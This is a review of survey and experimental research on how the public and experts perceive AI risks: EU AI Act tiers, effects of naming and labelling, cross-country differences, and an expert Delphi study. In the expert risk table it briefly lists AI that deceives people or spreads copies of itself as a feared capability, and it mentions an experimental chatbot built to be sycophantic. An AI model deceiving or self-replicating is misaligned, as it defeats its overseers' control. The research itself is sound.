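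Lima and colleagues conclude that people recognise that AI is risky but may not distinguish between the levels of risk that different systems pose. Their evidence is weaker for the highest risk levels than for the lowest, because the legal difference between high-risk and prohibited systems can be small. The EU AI Act bans AI that infers emotions in classrooms and workplaces, but not in shopping malls. It also bans police from using AI to predict someone's crimes from their personality, but treats prediction from criminal records as high-risk. Someone could think carefully about these two kinds of predictive policing and still see no reason to worry more about one than the other.

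The descriptions also made some prohibited systems sound milder than the ones the law bans. The Act prohibits exploiting people's age, disability or social situation where this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Participants read about a system that infers a person's income level to target political advertising. The researchers left the harm out of this description because mentioning it might have nudged participants towards a ban.

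The small gap between minimal-risk and high-risk systems, an average of 0.29 points, is harder to explain. The minimal-risk tier includes summarising books and recommending films, while the high-risk tier includes setting prison sentences and deciding which ambulance to send first.

Averages for whole tiers can hide differences between individual systems. About one in four participants wanted to ban a system that alters a person's face in a political advertisement, and as many wanted to ban one that identifies people's political views from their appearance and behaviour. Both figures are well above the prohibited tier's average, so some uses stand out, at least when people consider a ban.

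### Clearer differences in other studies

Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, asked 10,000 people how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. They recruited 500 people in each of the 20 countries, matched to its population by age and gender. Everyone rated their fear of AI in all six occupations from 0 (not at all afraid) to 100 (extremely afraid).

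Of the six occupations ranked, AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17. If each country had ranked the occupations at random, the chance of judges coming in the top two everywhere would be about one in 3.5 billion.

Dong and colleagues suggest that people compare the traits a job requires with the traits they think AI could have. Participants rated how much of each of eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and imagination, a good judge, doctor or other worker should have, and how much AI could ever have. For each person and occupation, the researchers counted the traits on which AI's potential met or exceeded the requirement. Each additional match was associated with about one point less fear on the 100-point scale.

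The effect is weak. The count of matches explained only 0.4% of the variation in individual fears, although it explained 40% of the variation in national averages for each occupation. This is the same effect of averaging that Sjöberg criticised in older research. The model was also worst at explaining the study's most consistent finding, the fear of AI judges, which it underestimated in most countries.

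A smaller survey varied how independently an AI system acts and how serious its mistakes could be. For *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, Rahman, Babiker and colleagues questioned 316 people from the United Kingdom and 323 from the Arab Gulf states in late 2023. Participants read about cleaning robots, whose mistakes would do little harm, and smart cars, whose mistakes could be serious. Each was described in a version that needs human guidance and a version that works largely alone. The table shows how strongly participants agreed, on average, that they were concerned about the technology's potential risks, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

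| System | United Kingdom | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot, guided by a person | 2.60 | 3.42 |
| Cleaning robot, working alone | 2.63 | 3.35 |
| Smart car, guided by a person | 4.44 | 4.06 |
| Smart car, driving largely alone | 5.16 | 4.26 |

The British respondents worried far more about cars than about cleaning robots. Letting the robot work alone added only 0.03 points to their concern, while letting the car drive largely alone added 0.72. This suggests that an AI system's independence matters mainly when a mistake could hurt someone. However, the study compared just two products, so the gap could be due to differences between them other than the seriousness of their mistakes.

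In a broader study, Gabbiadini and colleagues surveyed 399 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each person rated about half of 25 applications from 1 to 5 on their risk and value to society. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to group applications with similar scores. It produced six clusters, two of which contained only one application each.

| Cluster | Published risk | Published value |
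|---|---|---|
| Assisted surgery, medical diagnosis, drug combination | 3.85 | 2.73 |
| Translation, speech-to-text, traffic management, airfare prediction | 3.45 | 2.35 |
| Self-driving cars, voice assistants, product recommendations and others | 2.86 | 3.07 |
| Facial recognition, targeted advertising, recruitment and others | 2.27 | 3.38 |
| Chess player | 2.16 | 1.60 |
| Political propaganda chatbot | 1.67 | 3.90 |

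These results are very strange. They imply that people consider automatic translation much riskier than facial recognition, and that the application they find safest and most valuable is a chatbot that spreads political propaganda. Gabbiadini and colleagues suggest that people don't realise what such chatbots can do, and may not know that medical AI assists doctors instead of replacing them.

A simpler possibility is that the labels for risk and value were switched during the analysis. Swapping the columns would make propaganda chatbots the riskiest and least valuable application, medical uses the most valuable and the chess player the least risky. This is a guess based on the pattern of the numbers, but it makes the medical finding unsafe to rely on. Whichever column measured risk, participants distinguished sharply between applications, because both columns cover more than two points of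 a four-point range.

National surveys also find that people's opinion of AI depends on what it is used for. The third wave of *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a British government survey, asked people to choose between two possible applications, each with stated risks and benefits. The application generally influenced their choice more than the risks or benefits did. People were especially positive about using AI to detect cancer and to identify those who need financial support. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research from many countries, reports that people are somewhat more tolerant of AI's risks in healthcare and security than in recruitment and recommender systems.

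People can judge similar technology differently depending on its purpose. According to the review, Americans broadly accept using AI to identify criminal suspects but strongly oppose using it to watch crowds at protests or polling places. A survey that asked them to rate "AI surveillance" would average these opposite reactions.

Such results show which AI systems people will accept, not which ones they think are dangerous. People tolerate medical AI more, but this may be because of its benefits rather than because they think it is safer.

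A British survey series is better suited to separating these judgments. It asks about specific uses of AI because perceptions vary by application, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* The series comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research. The first wave surveyed over 4,000 adults in November 2022 (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, *How do people feel about AI?*, 2023). The second, in November 2024, asked about six of the same uses and two new ones (Ada Lovelace Institute, *How do people feel about AI*, 2025).

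The series also found that many people want rules for AI, as the 48-system study did. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of the 3,513 people in the second wave said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the first.

### How the question shapes the answer

The studies used scales of different lengths, so their gaps are easier to compare as shares of the whole scale.

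| Study | Comparison | Gap in points | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima and colleagues | minimal-risk and prohibited systems, average of 13 risks | 0.44 of 6 | 7% |
| Lima and colleagues | the same systems, risk to liberty | 0.67 of 6 | 11% |
| Rahman and colleagues, Gulf states | cleaning robots and smart cars | 0.78 of 5 | 16% |
| Rahman and colleagues, United Kingdom | cleaning robots and smart cars | 2.19 of 5 | 44% |
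| Gabbiadini and colleagues | clusters with the lowest and highest published risk | 2.18 of 4 | 55% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks because Gabbiadini and colleagues grouped applications by the scores participants gave them, which guarantees that the groups will differ. One of the two clusters in this comparison also contains only one application. The legal tiers, by contrast, were fixed before participants answered any questions, and each combines at least ten systems. Some of the difference between the studies arises because one compares extremes and the other compares broad averages.

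The amount of information probably matters more. Gabbiadini and colleagues described each application in roughly 80 to 105 words, including how people typically use it. In the survey of robots and cars, participants read that high criticality "implies serious consequences from AI errors", and the scenarios mentioned possible harms. Their answers therefore show that people respond to information about how serious a mistake would be, but not that they would think of it unprompted. Participants in the 48-system study read only one sentence about each system and had to imagine the rest. Lima and colleagues suggest that participants may have pictured several versions of each system, or rated cautiously because they knew so little.

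Seeing systems side by side also makes their differences more noticeable. A music recommender on its own may remind people of what they have heard about AI and personal data, but next to a system that sets prison sentences it looks harmless. In the 20-country study, everyone rated the same six occupations together. Rahman and colleagues write that each participant evaluated two of the four scenarios, but their analyses include nearly everyone's answers for all four. Most participants could therefore probably compare them.

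Participants in the 48-system study rated four systems one at a time without knowing what would come next, and some of them must have been given four from the same tier. If comparison matters, people should have separated the tiers more clearly on the fourth system than on the first. Lima and colleagues have put their data online, so other researchers could check this.

The systems may have received similar ratings partly because the questions were about rights. In a pilot with 100 people, many described the rule of law as a set of rules and missed that it also binds governments. Lima and colleagues rewrote the items in plainer language, but it is still hard to say how much risk an email assistant poses to someone's access to a fair trial. Participants who don't know can choose "moderate risk", the middle of the scale. Doing so for many of the 52 ratings would pull all the systems towards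 the same score.

Participants were also asked about risks to their own rights, with all ten worded personally, as in "your health" and "your equal treatment under the law". Many of the high-risk systems affect other people. A German citizen who thinks automated visa decisions are dangerous for immigrants could truthfully answer that they pose no risk to her own rights. Such answers would lower the scores of some of the systems that the Act treats most seriously. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gaps were also small for the questions about democracy and the rule of law, which were not personal.

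Forced choices have the opposite bias. If everyone in a survey rated one system's risk at 3.1 and another's at 3.0, they would all choose the first when asked which is riskier, despite the small difference. The British government's finding about choices between applications is therefore weak evidence of how far apart people place them. Rankings have the same problem. AI judges ranked near the top in all 20 countries, but they could have scored only a few points above lower-ranked systems in each.

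The findings therefore conflict less than they appear to. A stable order with small gaps fits nearly all of them. The exception is the large gap between robots and cars in Britain, where participants had been told about the stakes. Outside surveys, people probably encounter AI systems more the way Lima and colleagues' participants did, one at a time and with little explanation, although few people judge a new app against a list of 13 rights and values.

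### Do averages hide different groups?

An average rating of 3 could mean that everyone sees moderate risk. It could also mean that half the public fears police systems but not chatbots, while the other half does the reverse. In the second case, people would distinguish sharply between systems, but the average would hide those differences.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, looked for hidden groups among 5,255 American adults, using their answers to nine questions in an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey. Six questions asked how concerned people were about particular harms: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. The other three asked whether they were more excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation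 would go far enough.

Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that each person belongs to one of several groups that nobody can observe directly. Each group has its own probability of giving each answer, and within a group the answers are independent of one another. The probability of a particular set of answers is then

P(answers) = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × product of its probabilities for each answer)

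A computer searches for the shares and probabilities that make the actual answers most likely. In the most worried group, for example, the probability of being "extremely concerned" was 0.944 for impersonation, 0.944 for misuse of personal information and 0.738 for job loss. Under the model, about 66% of that group (0.944 × 0.944 × 0.738) would be extremely concerned about all three.

| Group | Share of adults | Typical answers |
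|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | mixed, often "not too" or "not at all" concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "somewhat concerned" about all six harms |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "very concerned" about all six harms |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "extremely concerned" about all six harms |

Rafe and colleagues' results support placing these groups on a single scale from low to high concern more than they support the researchers' own argument, which is that the groups differ in kind and no such scale can describe them. Three of the groups, with almost 90% of the population, differ mainly in which answer they chose for all six harms. No group worries about lost jobs but not impersonation, or the reverse.

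The number of groups is also partly a matter of judgment. The model's fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most the researchers tried. They chose four because the gains were shrinking and, with five groups, one would have held only 1.5% of people. The method also assumes that people's answers to different questions are independent within each group, but this did not hold for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. The reason may be that some people give similar answers to questions with the same response options.

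The averages hide large differences in how much people worry, but this analysis found no sign that people hold opposite views about what to worry about. The 48 systems may have received similar ratings because each person applied a general level of concern to whatever system came up. The most alarmed group also tended to see speeding, drink-driving and other local road hazards as more serious, which suggests that part of their concern is not specific to AI.

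The Pew questions covered harms from AI in general, though, and one item about a particular use points the other way. The Moderate Skeptics were the most doubtful that AI would drive better than people, averaging 2.64 on a scale from 1 (AI much better) to 4 (humans much better). The Extreme Alarm group averaged 2.42, close to the least worried group's 2.32. The differences are small, but a person's general alarm about AI doesn't determine what they think of self-driving cars. To find groups that fear different systems, researchers would need to ask each person to rate many systems, which neither the Pew survey nor the study of 48 systems did.

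Age, gender and politics do little to predict which of the four groups someone belongs to. All the demographic and political factors together improved the model's fit by 2.5%. Among them, gender mattered most for the least worried group. Men had about twice the odds of women of being in that group rather than among the Concerned Pragmatists. People aged 65 and over were less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be in either the least or the most worried group. Black respondents had 40% higher odds than white respondents of being in the most worried group, and Republicans had 20% higher odds than Democrats.

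Politics may matter more for some uses of AI than for others. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, examine how political orientation shapes British attitudes to particular applications. Political orientation made hardly any difference to views of mental health chatbots. NatCen reports that 52% of people on the left and 50% on the right saw faster access to support as a key benefit. People who agree about a benefit may still disagree about the risks, but this result is evidence against the idea that a person's politics decides how they see every AI system.

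### Differences between countries

Countries differ more in how much people worry than in which system they fear most. In the study of six occupations, average fear was above 64 points in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. To check whether these differences could be due to chance, Dong and colleagues built 20 artificial countries by drawing answers at random from the whole sample. For any one occupation, the artificial countries' averages typically differed from one another by one or two points, while the real countries' averages differed by about four to six. None of the national characteristics the researchers tested, including wealth, religiosity and investment in AI, predicted fear of AI in any occupation.

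Concern about AI in general also varies widely between countries. IT-Online reports that in a Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was about half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece.

Comparing levels of worry across countries is risky, because people in some cultures may be more likely to choose the ends of a scale. Choosing high numbers raises all of a person's ratings but doesn't change their order. The finding that people in every country rank AI judges among the roles they fear most is therefore more reliable than the finding that Indians fear AI more than Japanese people do. The order of the other occupations varied more between countries, and *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that the leading worry is job losses in India and South Africa but system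 failure in Japan.

In the survey of robots and cars, British and Gulf respondents both worried more about the cars than the robots, but the gap was nearly three times as large in Britain. Nationality may not be the reason, because the Gulf respondents were about eight years younger on average and many more of them had studied for a first degree. Rahman and colleagues avoided basing conclusions on direct comparisons between the two samples, partly because the groups might use the scales differently.

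Lima and colleagues were surprised to find that people in the United States, Germany, France and Spain largely agreed. They had expected Americans to differ from Europeans because of their different laws and attitudes to privacy. The sample included only Western countries, so the finding is weak evidence about the rest of the world. Germans and Americans rated AI systems as slightly less risky than the Spanish and French did, yet Americans were 11 percentage points more likely than Spaniards to want a system banned, and Germans were 8 points more likely. A country's average worry about an AI system is therefore a poor guide to how many of its people want it banned.

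## Does the name or label of a system change how dangerous it seems?

Participants in the 48-system study were given only one sentence about each system. When people have so little information, they may rely on the name. An employer could call the same scheduling software a computer program, an algorithm or artificial intelligence. The company selling it might call it an "AI agent", which suggests something more advanced that acts by itself. A regulator or a website might add a label such as "high-risk" or "AI-generated".

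Technical names clearly change what people think a system is like. They have less effect on how people judge it, and there is only weak evidence that they change how dangerous it seems. Experiments on platform notices have found small effects, while official risk labels and names like "agent" seem to be untested.

### Ten names for one thing

For *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) ran two online experiments, mostly with British participants. In the first, 397 people each answered questions about one of ten terms, assigned at random. The questions were otherwise identical, and nobody was told what the system did or how it worked. The table shows the average ratings for seven of the terms, on a scale from 1 to 5.

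| Term | Familiar | Controllable | Complex | Human-like | Competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.98 | 3.52 | 3.76 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Algorithm | 3.26 | 3.69 | 3.66 | 1.97 | 3.74 |
| Automated system | 3.46 | 3.64 | 3.19 | 1.82 | 3.71 |
| Computer program | 3.80 | 3.91 | 3.51 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Computer | 4.34 | 4.22 | 3.25 | 1.65 | 4.23 |
| Robot | 2.54 | 3.93 | 3.82 | 1.90 | 3.85 |
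| Sophisticated statistical model | 2.29 | 3.43 | 3.68 | 1.93 | 3.44 |

The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in familiarity ratings, but only 14% for controllability and 11% for complexity. "Artificial intelligence" had the highest human-likeness rating of the ten terms. People also thought AI was less controllable than a computer or a computer program. More surprisingly, they thought it was less controllable than a robot, perhaps because it is easier to imagine switching off a robot.

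The same participants then judged how well the system would do 13 tasks compared with a human, and the name made no reliable difference. On a five-point scale, every term's average was within 0.14 points of the average for "artificial intelligence". Ratings varied more by task, with predicting the weather scoring 1.84 points higher than diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human may have led people to treat every term as "not a human".

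In the second experiment, 622 new participants read a story that used the names. Each read one of two versions, chosen at random, about a worker called Chris. In one, a decision-maker uses data on past breakdowns to assign Chris a machine component to check. In the other, the decision-maker evaluates Chris's performance from the content and tone of recorded customer calls. The decision-maker was either a human manager or a system with one of six names, also chosen at random. The rest of each story stayed the same. Participants rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7.

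| Who or what decides | Fairness, evaluating Chris | Trust, evaluating Chris | Fairness, assigning work | Trust, assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
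| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

In the story where the system evaluated Chris, people rated it reliably fairer when it was called an algorithm or a statistical model than when it was called artificial intelligence. They also trusted it more under either of those names, or when it was called a robot, than when it was called artificial intelligence. Langer and colleagues describe these as overall effects, but their regression estimates them only for the evaluation story. When the system assigned work, fairness ratings for the six names differed by at most 0.35 points. A separate seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just did not vary reliably with the name in either story.

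The task affected fairness ratings more than the name did. People rated artificial intelligence 2.62 points fairer when it assigned work than when it evaluated Chris, while the largest gap between two names was 1.05 points. Neither experiment measured perceived danger, and someone can think a decision is unfair without thinking it is dangerous.

In *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, Ragot and colleagues collected words related to AI from 705 people, then tested how the terms affected the anxiety of 552 others. People saw computers more positively than robots and new technologies. The published abstract gives no effect sizes, so the experiment supports an effect of naming but doesn't show whether it is large enough to matter.

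### What people infer from a name

The most likely explanation for such effects is that people infer from a name how new a system is, how independently it acts and whether anyone can control it. The first experiment by Langer and colleagues partly supports this, since the names changed how familiar and controllable the systems seemed. If those impressions shape people's judgments, people should respond most favorably to familiar and controllable-sounding names in the story about Chris's evaluation.

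Across the six names that appear in both experiments, those rated more familiar or more controllable tended to be rated less fair, with correlations of −0.52 for familiarity and −0.41 for controllability. People judged "sophisticated statistical model" the fairest of the six, though it was the least familiar and least controllable. "Computer program" was the most familiar and almost the most controllable, but came second to last in fairness.

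Six names are too few to show that familiarity does harm, and only one includes the compliment "sophisticated". Both stories also stated that the system decided "autonomously without human intervention", so the names could have less effect on how independent it seemed. Still, the explanation should have predicted at least the direction of the differences.

How competent a name sounded matches the fairness ratings far better, with more competent-sounding names getting lower ratings (a correlation of −0.92). People may not mind a narrow statistical tool scoring phone calls but resent something that sounds capable of replacing their boss. This idea came from checking several properties for one that fitted six averages, so it needs a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

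Langer and colleagues offer another explanation, that names matter most where people already doubt that a machine should do the job. People are surprised to find a machine doing it, so they pay closer attention to whatever information they have, including the name. This fits the difference between the two stories, though two stories can't establish it.

### "Agent", "AGI" and "superintelligence"

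No published experiment seems to have randomly varied names such as "agent", "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or "superintelligence" while keeping the system the same. Some surveys have used such terms. *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a survey by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Americans had mixed views on developing high-level machine intelligence. But the survey can't show how much the name affected those views, because it didn't test a second name for comparison.

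The closest substitute for research on names or labels is research that varies a system's description. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) described an imaginary assistant called Corion to American participants. Some read that Corion "acts completely independently from others in the world" and had dropped its calculations to read about wind and heat. Others read that it could not turn itself on. Participants then rated Corion's autonomy and said how harmful they thought robots and AIs were.

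In the first experiment, with 254 people, the description raised Corion's perceived autonomy from 12 to 75 on a 100-point scale. Perceived harm rose by only about half a point out of seven, or 0.28 standard deviations. In two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, it rose by roughly 0.24 and 0.11 standard deviations, respectively. Support for banning advanced AI did not reliably change in any of the three experiments.

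So autonomy makes AI seem more harmful, as the explanation predicts, but only slightly. If seven statements and an example have such a small effect, the single word "agent" would probably have an even smaller one. However, the harm questions were about AI in general, and people might have worried more about Corion itself. The word "superintelligence" also suggests enormous power, which Corion, an office assistant, did not have.

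Human-like language could work in a similar way, by making a system seem to have a mind and intentions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the same articles in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* One version stated that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The 718 American participants answered questions about AI before and after reading the articles.

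Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When they combined articles about language models with articles about recommendation systems, they found evidence against a meaningful effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control to AI. For language models alone, the result for fear of losing control was inconclusive.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, and they lost confidence in safety testing. A single reading session can therefore change some opinions, but the style of the language had little effect in this experiment.

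### Notices from platforms and regulators

Labeling text as AI-written makes people doubt it slightly. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. About half saw a version that ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. This label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on concern about online misinformation.

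Some participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. Among them, the notice lowered perceived accuracy by only about 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 among everyone else. Wang and colleagues had predicted the reverse. They suggest that the explanation made generative AI seem more normal, which would mean part of the notice's effect came from novelty. This is the best evidence here that novelty matters, though it concerns doubts about an article's accuracy, not fear of the system that wrote it.

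In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot designed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on their opinion of the chatbot, perhaps because most of them already knew. Banners warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but people were no less convinced that they were in the right. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give a false sense of protection.

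No experiment seems to have tested whether calling a system "high-risk" makes people think it is more dangerous. The closest research is on labels that certify an AI system as trustworthy, and *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports mixed results on whether they increase trust. The 48-system study compared systems from different legal tiers but did not test the effect of the tiers' names.

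The effect of a "high-risk" label is hard to predict. People might take it as an expert warning, or it might reassure them that somebody is supervising the system. Reassurance is plausible because most British adults in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey said regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Researchers could test this by describing the same exam-grading system to everyone and telling half of them that the law classes it as high-risk.

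### When two polls disagree

A difference of about one point on a rating scale can produce very different headlines. In the second experiment by Langer and colleagues, participants rated how fair or unfair it was for Chris, a worker, that a named system "evaluates his performance". If the answers follow a bell curve with the published averages and spreads, a newspaper that counts every rating of 5 or more as "fair" could report that 15% of people think it fair for artificial intelligence to evaluate a worker, or that 39% think it fair for a sophisticated statistical model to do so. For assigning maintenance work, the figures would be 84% and 82%.

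Real polls usually differ in more than the name they use for a system. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two American polls from 2025. Ipsos asked whether the benefits of "products and services using artificial intelligence" outweigh the drawbacks, and people were almost evenly split. Pew asked how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life and found far more people concerned than excited. Second Raven asked 500 adults one of the polls' questions, interviewed them about their answers and concluded that respondents had different things in mind when they heard "AI".

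That may be true, but the two results can be explained without it. Imagine 100 people, of whom 50 are more concerned than excited, 10 are more excited than concerned, and 40 feel both equally. Suppose the 50 concerned people think AI products have more drawbacks than benefits, and the other 50 think the opposite. The first poll would find an even split, and the second would find five times as many people concerned as excited, even though nobody changed their opinion and everyone could be thinking of the same AI. The results differ because one poll asks about benefits and the other about feelings, and because only the second offers a middle answer.

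To measure the effect of the name, a pollster would have to ask half the sample about "products and services using artificial intelligence" and the other half about "artificial intelligence", and offer both halves the same answers. Some surveys mix terms, which makes the effect harder to measure. The survey behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used "robots/AIs", "AI systems", "LLMs" (large language models) and "chatbots" in different places.

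Other parts of a question can matter at least as much as the name. *AI Topline 1* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) found that 48.6% of 2,519 American adults surveyed in October 2025 saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. The answers differed by almost 14 percentage points, although both questions used the same name for the technology.

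Polls that repeat the same question avoid most of these problems, so their trends are more trustworthy than comparisons between different polls. But what people understand by "AI" can still change between rounds. Someone who answered in early 2022 had probably never talked to a chatbot like ChatGPT, while someone answering in 2026 might think of a program that works on its own for a day.

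## Do the public and experts fear the same things about AI?

People can tell a pollster that AI is risky without saying what they think might go wrong. Researchers who survey specialists usually ask how likely and how bad particular harms would be. Comparing the two kinds of survey shows whether the public shares the experts' fears, but not which group is right.

### What experts fear

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets them correct misunderstandings and change their minds without deferring to the most famous experts. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.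 According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included university researchers, national policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risks for banks and other large companies.

The 24 risks range from discrimination and loss of privacy to environmental harm and AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 experts rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. The scale described ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

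| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | none | under $10,000 | slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | none, but possibly severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | authoritarian takeover |
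| 5. Catastrophic | more than 1 million | $100 billion or more | global democratic collapse |

Multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the results gives the average severity of a risk. The five highest averages, shown below, assume business as usual, meaning that governments and organisations take no extra precautions against AI.

| Risk | What it covers | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
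|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI that can deceive people, hack, design weapons or spread copies of itself | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | companies or countries racing one another and releasing unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | people using AI to attack others | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | AI concentrating wealth and power in a few hands | 3.47 | 18.0% |
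| False information | AI spreading errors inadvertently | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Competitive dynamics is an unusual item because racing doesn't hurt anyone directly. MIT Sloan describes it as a condition that can make other risks worse.

The order within the top five means little, as only 0.05 points separate the highest and lowest. Risks with the same average severity can also have different chances of catastrophe. Suppose one expert gives a risk a 5% chance of causing negligible harm, 15% minor, 30% substantial, 30% severe and 20% catastrophic. Another expert gives a different risk 5% minor, 50% substantial, 40% severe and 5% catastrophic. Both risks have an average severity of 3.45, but the first is four times as likely to cause a catastrophe. This is how false information can come within 0.05 points of dangerous capabilities despite a much lower chance of catastrophe.

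The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures into an overall chance of catastrophe, because they never asked for a combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The categories also overlap, so an attack with a virus that AI helped to design could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

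The experts also judged a second scenario, in which governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective precautions. They rated all 24 risks as less severe in this scenario, but still gave five of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Their estimate for competitive dynamics fell more, from about 17% to 7%.

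These probabilities may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and they rated only their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. But "catastrophe" includes a loss of $100 billion as well as mass death. The researchers raised that threshold from $10 billion during testing because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

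No single fear dominated among the experts. When all of them chose up to three top concerns from the full list, only 26.8% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation (23.5%) came next, followed by disinformation and influence (22.1%), with dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality tied at 21.6%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only 20th for severity, so the same panel can rank risks differently depending on whether it is asked about concern or the scale of the harm.

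### The level of worry

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. The public sample came from a survey panel and roughly matched the German population. The experts were a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach. The researchers contacted about 450 people, including their own collaborators and people who had recently published papers, and encouraged them to forward the invitation. Most of the experts who took part lived in Germany. Half had worked in AI for five years or less, and 11 described their knowledge of it as basic.

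Each participant read 15 statements, chosen at random from a set of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. Some were ordinary, such as AI teaching students, and others were far-fetched, such as AI being omniscient. Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. The table shows average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100.

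| Rating | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risk to oneself | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The public saw more risk than the experts did, by about 15 points, or 8% of the scale. This gap is modest, because individual ratings in both groups varied by about 60 points around the average. But the public's concern was more uniform across the 71 statements, with published averages on the risky side of the scale for 68 of them, compared with 52 for the experts.

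The public even gave the prospect of AI creating many jobs a risk rating of 29.0, compared with the experts' −21.3. New jobs are not an obvious danger, so some respondents may have been thinking of the jobs that would disappear, while others may have been expressing their general opinion of AI. Some of the difference between the two groups' overall risk ratings probably comes from a general dislike of AI rather than fear of what the statements describe.

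### The order of worry

The public and experts agreed much more on which developments are likely than on how likely they are. Across the 71 statements, the two groups' average likelihood ratings correlated at 0.73. Brauner and colleagues don't report the equivalent figure for risk, but their published averages give a correlation of 0.80. Both groups rated AI misuse by criminals as the greatest risk to themselves, and both ranked AI determining warfare third.

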